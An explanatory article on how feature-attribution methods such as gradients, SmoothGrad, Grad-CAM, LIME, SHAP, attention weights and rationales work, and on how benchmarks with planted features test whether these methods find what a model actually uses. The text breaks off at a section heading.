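# How saliency maps, attention weights and rationales fail when the important features are known

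## How saliency maps, attention weights and rationales assign importance

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, mattered. A saliency map lays these scores over an image or a text. Attention weights are numbers that some networks already compute when making a prediction, and that people read as scores. A rationale is a cruder form of attribution in which one half of a model passes a subset of the input words to the other half and discards the rest.

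People usually want saliency maps, attention weights and rationales so that they can check which features a model relies on. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) imagine a neural network that learns to detect cancer from X-ray images taken at a general hospital and a specialised cancer centre. The centre's images contain many more cancers, and each one has a small timestamp in the top-left corner. Because the stamp predicts cancer very well, the network may learn to detect the stamp and ignore the tissue. Its accuracy would be high on further images from the same two places, but could fall sharply at a third hospital that stamps every image or none.

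The link between stamp and cancer is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. A model that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to learn one, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. They also describe an unintended shortcut, in which a classifier trained to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" relied on words like "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Its accuracy was 94% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects,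 where guessing would give about 50%.

A hospital that already suspects the stamp can test for it without an attribution method, by running the network on each image with and without the stamp and comparing the predictions. But nobody can list every artefact in advance. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the diagnosis, which a person would not think to check. A working attribution method would put the ID number at the top of the list, and a reader would see at once that something was wrong. So people train a model, compute attributions and look through them for features the model should not be using. This works only if the attributions mark the features the model used.

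### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". A feature is one part of the input, here a pixel or a word. For every class $c$ the network computes a raw score $f_c(x)$ from the input $x$. This score is the logit, and the network's answer is the class with the highest one. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities:

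$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

Logits of 2 for "cancer" and 0 for "no cancer" become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

Saliency methods often explain a class's logit instead of its probability. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives a reason when discussing a related technique, which generates an image typical of a class. A class's probability can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall, so the rise is weak evidence about the class itself.

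The gradient of a logit is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for pixel $i$, written $\partial f_c/\partial x_i$, is the rate at which the logit changes when that pixel alone changes slightly. If the slope is 3, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03.

### Saliency from gradients

Simonyan and colleagues start from a model simple enough to need no explaining. Suppose the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels, $f_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Then the size of each weight shows how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to one particular image it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that local approximation are the gradient. The **Gradient** method therefore scores each pixel by

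$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A colour pixel has three slopes, one each for its red, green and blue values. Simonyan and colleagues keep the largest in absolute value, while Zhou and colleagues add the three absolute values.

A bright spot on such a map marks a pixel where a tiny change would move the score a lot. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), describes it more broadly as a pixel the network is "looking at". But a network can rely on a pixel that the map leaves dark, because small changes have no effect once the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ its slope is zero, so the Gradient method assigns no importance to the only feature. The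 map could likewise leave the stamp dark if the stamp has already pushed the cancer score as high as it will go.

Gradient maps also tend to look like static. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the slopes fluctuate sharply between images that a person could not tell apart, so that the slope at any single image is partly an accident. **SmoothGrad** makes $n$ copies of the image, adds fresh random noise $\epsilon_k$ to each, and averages the gradients:

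$$\hat{M}_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f_c(x+\epsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues suggest noise of 10% to 20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values, and about 50 copies. The average keeps plus and minus signs, so opposite slopes can cancel. Some versions take absolute values first. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the signed average is exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the model, while the absolute version is not the gradient of any such model. Smilkov and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the static is accurate and the network really does depend on pixels scattered across the image.

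**Grad-CAM** moves the calculation away from the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a grid of responses, a feature map, showing where its pattern occurs. Deep in the network these patterns can be things like object parts. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, usually the last convolutional one. They average the logit's gradient over the $Z$ positions of each map to get one weight per map, then add up the maps using those weights:

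$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. The map is also coarse. In VGG, a standard network of the time, the last layer gives a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched over the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. A map this coarse can pick out the top-left corner of an X-ray but cannot trace the digits of a timestamp. Some networks average their last feature maps and feed the averages straight into a linear output layer. In these networks, Grad-CAM's weights amount to the output layer's own weights, and the method reduces to an older one called class activation mapping (CAM).

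### Saliency from switching features off

A different approach is to remove parts of the input and watch the prediction. **LIME**, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, treats the model as a black box and needs no gradients. For an image, it starts from a division into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the model on each copy, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results:

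$$\min_g \; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $f(z)$ is the model's probability for the class on the altered copy $z$, and $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches were kept. The factor $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies at a small distance $D$ from the original, and $\Omega$ limits how many patches the explanation may use. A patch's score is its coefficient in $g$. For text, the method uses words instead of patches.

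LIME's explanation is local by design, so a feature can matter for this image and hardly at all for the model in general, or the reverse. It can score only the pieces it starts with. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a behavior that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain.

**SHAP** also compares inputs with parts missing, but it divides credit using a rule from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who earn a sum together to divide it. The players join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount the total rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over all possible orders of joining.

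Suppose the X-ray has two features, the stamp and a tumour, and the cancer score is 0 with neither, 0.6 with the stamp alone, 0.4 with the tumour alone and 0.8 with both. If the stamp arrives first it adds 0.6. If it arrives second it adds $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The tumour adds 0.4 or 0.2 and gets 0.3, and the two values sum to 0.8. With $v(S)$ for the score when only the features in $S$ are present, the calculation for two features is

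$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing) + v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

and for $d$ features, with $N$ the set of all of them,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is just the probability that exactly the features in $S$ arrive before feature $i$.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used Shapley values to divide the gap between a model's prediction for an input and its average prediction among the input's features. They proved that, once $v$ is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores account for the whole prediction, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of other features.

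The theorem does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. Most networks cannot accept an image with missing pixels, so those pixels must be given values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the expected prediction given the visible features, then simplify in practice by treating features as independent. In the X-ray data, when only the stamp is visible, following the definition means filling in tissue from other stamped images, most of which show cancer, while treating features as independent means filling in tissue from all images, stamped or not.

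Exact Shapley values also need $v$ for every one of the $2^d$ subsets, which is hopeless for an image. Kernel SHAP approximates them with a regression much like LIME's, under a different weighting of the altered copies. Another shortcut goes through a method of Sundararajan and colleagues. **Integrated Gradients** moves in a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$, accumulates the slopes along the way, and multiplies each feature's total by the distance that the feature has moved:

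$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$, and because the path crosses the region where the score was still rising, a feature whose slope has since gone flat can still get credit. GradientSHAP, the version of SHAP that Zhou and colleagues use, averages this quantity over many baselines drawn from the data:

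$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,t}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

with $t$ uniform between 0 and 1.

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can give different attributions even for a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it attributes the entire rise from 0 to 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley value attributes half to each feature, because the output rises only when the second feature changes from its baseline value, and each feature is second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

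**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network. At each layer, it splits a unit's share among the units that fed it. The basic version splits the share in proportion to what each of those units contributed. The total stays the same at every layer, so the pixel scores sum to the output score.

### Attention weights

The methods so far work on a model from outside, after training. Attention weights are already inside it. Zhou and colleagues use a typical text classifier of this kind. It begins by turning each word into a list of numbers. A recurrent network then works through the sentence one word at a time, carrying forward a running summary, and a bidirectional one does this in both directions. For each position $i$ the two summaries together form a vector $h_i$. The attention mechanism then computes

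$$s_i = q\cdot\tanh(W h_i + b), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad h = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

The network learns the matrix $W$ and the vectors $b$ and $q$ during training, and $q$ is the same for every sentence. Each position gets a score $s_i$, softmax turns the scores into weights $a_i$, and the weighted sum $h$ represents the whole sentence. A final linear layer turns $h$ into logits. In a three-word sentence with scores of 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

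The attention weight $a_i$ applies to the vector at position $i$, which already mixes in information from the surrounding words. A large weight at "beer" may therefore be due to the "terrible" just before it. The weights are positive and sum to one, so they resemble shares of credit, but researchers have disputed since 2019 whether they can be read as importance.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each position computes its own query instead of using the single shared $q$. This happens in every layer and in several parallel "heads", so one sentence produces many tables of weights. To get one score per word, these tables have to be combined, for instance by attention rollout, which multiplies the tables of successive layers together.

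### Rationales

A rationale model builds the explanation into the prediction. It consists of two networks. The selector goes through the whole text and marks each word with a 1 (keep) or a 0 (drop). The predictor receives only the words that the selector kept, and classifies the text from those. Left to itself the selector could keep everything, so training usually adds a penalty for long rationales, and often another for scattered ones:

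$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\mathrm{loss}(\mathrm{predictor}(z\odot x),\,y)\big] + \lambda_1\sum_i z_i + \lambda_2\sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}|$$

Here $z$ is the list of ones and zeros, $z \odot x$ is the text with the dropped words blanked out, and $y$ is the correct label.

The selection $z$ is hard to train because networks learn by following gradients, and a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The selector gives each word a probability of staying, the training program draws a selection at random, and the probabilities then shift towards selections that led to good predictions and away from those that led to bad ones. This signal is noisy because a good result does not show which of the chosen words helped. Continuous relaxation lets each $z_i$ take values between 0 and 1 that vary smoothly with the selector's parameters, so ordinary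 gradient training works on both networks at once. Each $z_i$ is still exactly 0 or exactly 1 much of the time, so some words are removed entirely.

This design guarantees that the predictor cannot use a word left out of the rationale, which no saliency map can guarantee. The guarantee doesn't extend to the selector, which processes the full text, and the rationale doesn't show why the selector chose those words. The rationale can also include words that the predictor doesn't use.

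### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the X-ray network has learned to rely on the stamp in the top-left corner of the image. A saliency map that highlights that corner is correct, even if a radiologist concludes from it that the software is broken. A map that highlights a shadow in the lung is wrong about the network, although the radiologist finds it plausible.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. The lung map is plausible but unfaithful, and the corner map is the reverse. For someone hunting for shortcuts, a plausible but unfaithful map is worse than none because it leads them to stop looking. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction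 that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Expert approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness, because the map is needed precisely when the radiologist doesn't already know how the network works. Better decisions by users cannot establish it either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A milder concern applies to SmoothGrad. Its maps are easier to read than raw gradients, but Zhou and colleagues note that it is not clear that a saliency map should be smooth.

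Jacovi and Goldberg are also suspicious of models that supposedly explain themselves. Others had described attention as "inherently interpretable", and Jacovi and Goldberg treat this as a claim that needs testing like any other. They also think that perfect faithfulness is out of reach, since an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, and they would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Measuring this still requires something to compare the explanation with. In the hospital nobody knows which features the network used, so researchers build datasets in which they plant the important features.

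## The case for testing attributions with planted features

Zhou and colleagues argue that an attribution method should have to find features that a model is known to use before anyone trusts it to find unknown ones. Calling a gradient or a Shapley value "importance" needs justification beyond the mathematics, which nobody disputes. LIME and SHAP define attribution differently, and perhaps both definitions are reasonable, but either method would give a bad explanation if it highlighted features that the model ignores. Programmers catch comparable errors with unit tests, in which they run code on an input whose correct output they already know.

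For a model trained on real data, the correct attribution is normally unknown, so researchers have mostly relied on substitutes for it.

### Agreement, deletion and retraining

The easiest substitute for knowing the important features is to compare an attribution with what people would have highlighted, but this measures only plausibility. Zhou and colleagues mention that text classifiers may pick up on grammatical quirks that happen to correlate with one label. A rationale made up of those quirks would be faithful to such a classifier but would still score badly against human annotations.

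Deletion tests leave people out of it. The researcher removes the features with the highest scores, a few at a time, and records how fast the prediction falls. A steep fall is supposed to indicate a good attribution. Zhou and colleagues give a two-feature example where this goes wrong. Suppose a model computes the OR function, so that its output is 1 whenever at least one of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1, and suppose both are 1:

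$$f(1,1)=1, \qquad f(0,1)=f(1,0)=1, \qquad f(0,0)=0$$

The two features matter equally, and the Shapley value gives each of them ½. But if the researcher removes either one first, the output stays at 1 and that feature looks useless. Removing a third feature that the model ignores would also leave the output at 1, so a single removal can't distinguish a feature the model uses from one it doesn't. The X-ray network could easily behave like this if a stamp and an obvious tumour are each enough to make it predict cancer with high confidence.

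Deletion tests also have to replace each removed pixel with something. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, while networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same damage reached 63.53%. So most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than the loss of information, and a deletion test doesn't separate the two effects.

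The choice of filler can determine which attribution method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Back to the Baseline* for a model that is a weighted sum of its features. Take one feature with weight 2 and value 1, and another with weight 1 and value 3. Setting each to zero changes the output by 2 and 3 respectively, so the second feature matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1 and 0.5, so the first matters more. Integrated Gradients is among the best-scoring methods when the filler is zero, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad score best when it is noise. Picard and colleagues also compared more than 15 methods on a standard image network, and the ranking again changed with the filler.

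Insertion tests instead start from an image of pure filler and add back the highest-scoring pixels first. Their rankings are steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80% of the insertion score accumulates while the image is still far from anything in the training data. They think this explains the steadiness, because maps score better the sooner they bring the image close to the training data. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that even entirely black inputs can produce high confidence.

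Despite these problems, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still measures faithfulness by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, though it acknowledges that the result can depend on the settings. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with each other, and the method that ranked first on one metric often ranked last on another.

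Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network's accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels probably carried information. To check the method, they made artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16 and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Accuracy fell rapidly in the ordinary deletion test, as if the ranking were good, but with ROAR it did not fall until the informative features began to be removed. On photographs, Gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings under ROAR, and only two variants of SmoothGrad clearly beat random rankings.

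ROAR fixes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it evaluates an attribution on a different network from the one the attribution explains. Zhou and colleagues imagine a model that uses only $x_1$, in data where $x_2$ would serve equally well. A correct attribution ranks $x_1$ highest. But when ROAR removes $x_1$ and retrains, the new model learns $x_2$ instead and stays accurate, so the correct attribution scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues had recognised this risk, and they measure accuracy at several levels of removal to look for a sudden drop when the last of the interchangeable features is removed. Such a drop would reveal the redundancy, but not which of the features the original model used.

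ROAR also gives some maps better scores because of their shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed a random half of each image in a set of bird photographs. When they removed scattered pixels, the retrained network reached 71% accuracy. When they removed one solid rectangle, it reached 28%. Neither choice depended on a model, yet by ROAR's standard the rectangle is a much better explanation. They then blurred the maps of ordinary attribution methods. Blurring cannot add information about the network, but it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. With ROAD, a variant meant to correct some of ROAR's biases, the score improved in 78 of 81.

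In their extreme case, two features are independent coin flips and the label copies the first. A map that always ranks the first feature highest, whatever the model does, gets a perfect ROAR score, because removing that feature removes all information about the label. Song and colleagues still see a use for ROAR if researchers also report how blurry the maps are. ROAR also has the advantage of running on natural data, unlike a test with planted features.

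### Forcing a model to use the planted feature

Planting a feature is not enough to produce a known answer, because the model may not use it. Suppose a researcher takes X-rays without stamps, adds a stamp to every cancer image and trains a network that reaches 95% accuracy. The network may have learned the stamp, or it may equally have learned to recognise tumours and ignored the stamp, in which case a saliency map that does not highlight the stamp is correct. Zhou and colleagues rule out the second possibility by corrupting the labels before they plant the feature.

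They call this step label reassignment. Each image keeps its label with probability $r$ and otherwise gets the opposite one. A classifier that recognised every tumour perfectly could now do no better than to predict the original label, which matches the new label with probability $r$, or the opposite label, which matches with probability $1-r$. So the expected accuracy of any classifier that works from the original content has a ceiling:

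$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1-r)$$

At $r=0.8$ the ceiling is 80%. At $r=0.5$ the new labels are random, so the tissue contains no information about them and the ceiling is 50%. For more than two classes, a table $R$ gives the probability of turning each old label into each new one, and the ceiling is its largest entry.

The researcher then alters the images according to their new labels, for example by stamping all the images that are now "cancer" and leaving the others alone. Each alteration has to be local. Its effective region is the set of pixels that it changes,

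$$\phi_l(x) = \{\, i : [q(m_l,x)]_i \neq x_i \,\}$$

where $q(m_l,x)$ is the image $x$ after alteration $m_l$. If a network trained on these images beats the ceiling, it must be getting information from the alterations, because there is nowhere else to get it.

Half of the images have no stamp, and the network classifies those correctly too, using the empty corner as evidence for "no cancer". On these images, a correct map would highlight the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues give a trickier case in which positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network could check only the top edge and classify an image as negative whenever there is no watermark there. On a negative image, a correct map would then highlight the blank top edge and not the visible watermark at the bottom. A test that required the map to highlight the visible watermark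 would mark it as wrong.

The ground-truth attribution is therefore the joint effective region, the union of all the places that any of the alterations could have changed in this image:

$$\phi_\cup(x) = \bigcup_l \phi_l(x)$$

With a single stamp in a fixed position, this is the region where the stamp goes, even in images without the stamp. If the stamp can appear anywhere inside a rectangle, this is the whole rectangle.

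The ceiling applies to expected accuracy, and a classifier could beat it on a finite test set by luck. Take 200 test images and $r=0.5$. A classifier that ignores the stamp is guessing coin flips, and for 95% accuracy it would have to guess at least 190 of them correctly:

$$\sum_{n=190}^{200} \binom{200}{n}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{200} \approx 1.5\times10^{-44}$$

Luck is therefore not a serious explanation here, but it becomes one when the ceiling is close to the accuracy achieved. With $r=0.9$, a classifier that ignored the stamp and recognised every tumour would reach 95% on 200 images about 0.8% of the time. Even when luck is ruled out, beating a ceiling of 90% shows only that the network makes some use of the stamp, since the tissue still predicts the label well. The cleanest tests use $r=0.5$, where nearly all of the accuracy must come from the planted feature.

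### Scoring the attributions

Zhou and colleagues set two requirements. Let $F_C$ be the features that the model must use and $F_N$ be features that say nothing about the label, such as a white border added to randomly chosen images. The attribution should go to $F_C$, and it should not go to $F_N$. For methods that score every feature, they measure both with the share of total absolute attribution that falls on a set $F$. With $s_i$ for the score of feature $i$ and $D$ for the number of features,

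$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D}|s_i|}$$

If $F_C$ contains everything the model uses, Attr% on $F_C$ should be close to 1. Slightly less than 1 is acceptable, since a network with 95% accuracy may use other features on a few images. Attr% has to be compared with the size of the region, because a map that gives every pixel the same score gets an Attr% of 0.4 when the joint effective region covers 40% of an image.

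The requirement about $F_N$ needs more care because an imperfect network might really respond to the white border, and a map that highlighted the border would then be faithful. Zhou and colleagues reply that any such response can only hurt accuracy, so attribution to the border should shrink towards zero as accuracy rises. This argument works for a border that is unrelated to everything else in the image, but it doesn't cover suppressor variables, which carry no information about the label by themselves yet help a model remove noise from another feature.

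A rationale selects words without grading them, and a selector could include every planted word simply by keeping the whole text. For rationales, Zhou and colleagues therefore use precision, the share of selected words that are planted, and recall, the share of planted words that the rationale includes. Here $F$ is the set of selected words:

$$\mathrm{Pr}(F) = \frac{|F\cap F_C|}{|F|}, \qquad \mathrm{Re}(F) = \frac{|F\cap F_C|}{|F_C|}$$

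Consider a review of 100 words, 8 of them planted. A 10-word rationale that includes 6 of the planted words has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.75. Keeping all 100 words raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 0.08.

Nobody can run this test on the hospital's own network, because that network has already learned from the hospital's labels. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, before analysing the real model, its developers train similar models that have to use a known feature and check whether the planned attribution method finds it. None of the methods that Zhou and colleagues tried was fully satisfactory. A pass would not guarantee anything about the real model, but a failure would be hard to dismiss, since a single conspicuous mark in a known place should be about the easiest shortcut to find.

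### Earlier planted designs and their loopholes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, had already argued that a method which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. Their benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, made by pasting objects such as dogs and backpacks into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Every kind of object appears in every kind of scene. Two networks are trained on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. When Yang and Kim removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.

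They could therefore say that the dog matters more to one network than to the other, without having to say exactly how much it matters to either. BAM uses this in three measurements:

- The model contrast score is the difference between the attribution that the object gets in the object network and the attribution it gets in the scene network. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM had the largest contrast. Guided backpropagation drew the dog's edges in much the same way for networks that relied on the dog to very different degrees.
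- The input dependence rate is the share of images in which the pasted object gets less attribution from the scene network than the piece of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and Gradient did best.
- The input independence rate uses a patch that still looks like a dog but that Yang and Kim have adjusted until it barely changes the network's output. It is the share of images in which adding the patch changes the attribution there by no more than 10%. Apart from Grad-CAM and Gradient, most methods gave the useless dog much more attribution in over 80% of the examples.

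Gradient did well on the second and third measurements but poorly on the first, so even with partly known answers, there was no single ranking of methods.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, went further and specified what the map should look like. They pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It scored 97% on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. They concluded that a correct map should highlight only the background, and they compared the maps from 15 methods with this ideal using a similarity index on which identical images score 1. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70.

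The other two, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored below 0.08, although they were the two SmoothGrad variants that did best in ROAR. Adebayo and colleagues also used a second, more lenient ideal, on which all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 and VarGrad came first. But they built this ideal by weighting the first with each method's own map of the background alone, so the score partly compares a method with itself. I would give more weight to the first set of scores, which support a more modest conclusion than Adebayo and colleagues' claim that the methods can diagnose a spurious background.

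The methods did worse in Adebayo and colleagues' other tests. The researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, and the map for a mislabelled image looked almost the same as the map from a network that had learned the right label. They also replaced the weights in the upper layers of a trained network with random numbers, and guided backpropagation and several relatives, including some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, still produced nearly the same maps. They then asked 54 people to decide whether dog-breed classifiers were ready for sale. The participants judged mainly by the classifiers' predictions. They were unsure about the classifier that relied on backgrounds, even though most of them noticed that its maps highlighted the wrong part of the image.

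Zhou and colleagues found three loopholes in these designs. The most serious is that the animals in the birds-and-dogs data still predict the label perfectly. A network they trained on this data was highly accurate on backgrounds alone, on animals alone and on both together. High accuracy on backgrounds shows that the network can use them, but not that it ignores the animals, so a map that highlights the dog might be right. BAM has a similar problem when dogs appear only in bamboo forests, because the forest alone is enough to identify the scene.

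Yang and Kim checked whether the network relied on the dog by removing it from the images, and accuracy on bamboo forests fell from 97% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues object that a network may behave erratically on images unlike its training data. That objection seems stronger for BAM's objects on plain grey backgrounds than for an ordinary photograph of a forest.

A subtler loophole is the dog's outline, since cutting a dog out of a bamboo forest leaves a hole whose shape is enough to identify the animal. A network could be using this contour when its map highlights the forest right up to the dog's edge, even though the map seems to prove that it ignores the dog. The last loophole is that the absence of another class's feature can also be evidence for the target class. Both designs count attribution as correct only where the target class has its own planted feature, so a map can fail the test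 for correctly marking the place where another class's feature is missing. Random labels close the first loophole, and the joint effective region closes the other two because nothing outside it carries information about the label.

### How benchmarks of 2026 build their ground truth

Several recent benchmarks plant a feature and avoid natural content that could also predict the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, which have no connection with the shapes. In a real photograph of a bird, a network may also use the background, so outlining the bird would not be enough. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package for time series, adds a short pattern that differs between classes to a background signal and records the pattern's position. Both infer, as label reassignment with $r=0.5$ does,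 that an accurate model is probably using the planted feature if nothing else in the data predicts the label.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure importance on the trained model instead. They distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction, and they want the second. Their starting point is FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, wings and other parts, which Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth published in 2023. The importance of part $S_j$ is the change in the model's output when that part disappears:

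$$g_j = f(x) - f(x\setminus S_j)$$

This works like a deletion test, but the training data already include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are familiar to the model. It also works for inaccurate models, because the correct answer comes from the model's own behaviour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point on the outline. They also added a table of numbers with three features. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, no method scored above 0.38 on the silhouettes or 0.52 on the time series.

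On the table, Gradient scored 0.98 and the other five methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The ground truth there is the change in output when one feature drops by a hundredth of its range. That is almost the slope, so Gradient was bound to win, and its score is weaker evidence for the method than it seems. The formula also brings back the OR problem. If a beak and a wing are each enough to identify a bird, removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so both get an importance of zero.

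In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) tests attribution methods on three artificial tasks. Each task has 20 features, only five or six of which affect the label, and the formula that generates the labels also gives the correct attribution for every example. One measurement, noise feature mass, is Attr% on the features that have no effect. Katakam uses it to compare four established methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which filters out directions in which the model's gradients rarely point across the training data.

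| Share of attribution on noise features | Linear task | Sparse nonlinear task | Interaction task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Equal scores for all features | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

LIME does well when the true rule is a weighted sum, the kind of rule it fits, but on the other two tasks it comes close to giving every feature the same score. The important features are known from the formula that generated the labels, but the network may have learned a different rule. For this reason, Katakam leaves out the examples that the network gets wrong. That may not be enough, because the labels contain random errors and the network still reached 100% accuracy on its training data for the two nonlinear tasks. It must have memorised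 some of those errors, quite possibly using the noise features, in which case some of the attribution counted as a mistake would be correct.

Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, one about incomes and one about credit card defaults. The five methods all scored about 0.4, within 0.01 of one another, although on the artificial linear task the worst had put more than four times as much attribution on noise as the best.

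## The case that method settings and test design explain the failures

A good attribution method can score poorly if the researcher runs it with an unsuitable setting or on the wrong kind of network, or if the test counts correct maps as wrong. Some researchers think these problems explain much of the record of poor results, and that attributions work when the method, settings and model suit each other. They criticize the randomization tests, which many people take as grounds for rejecting certain methods outright. They also point to some tests where the important features are known and attributions find them almost every time.

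### Tests that scramble the network

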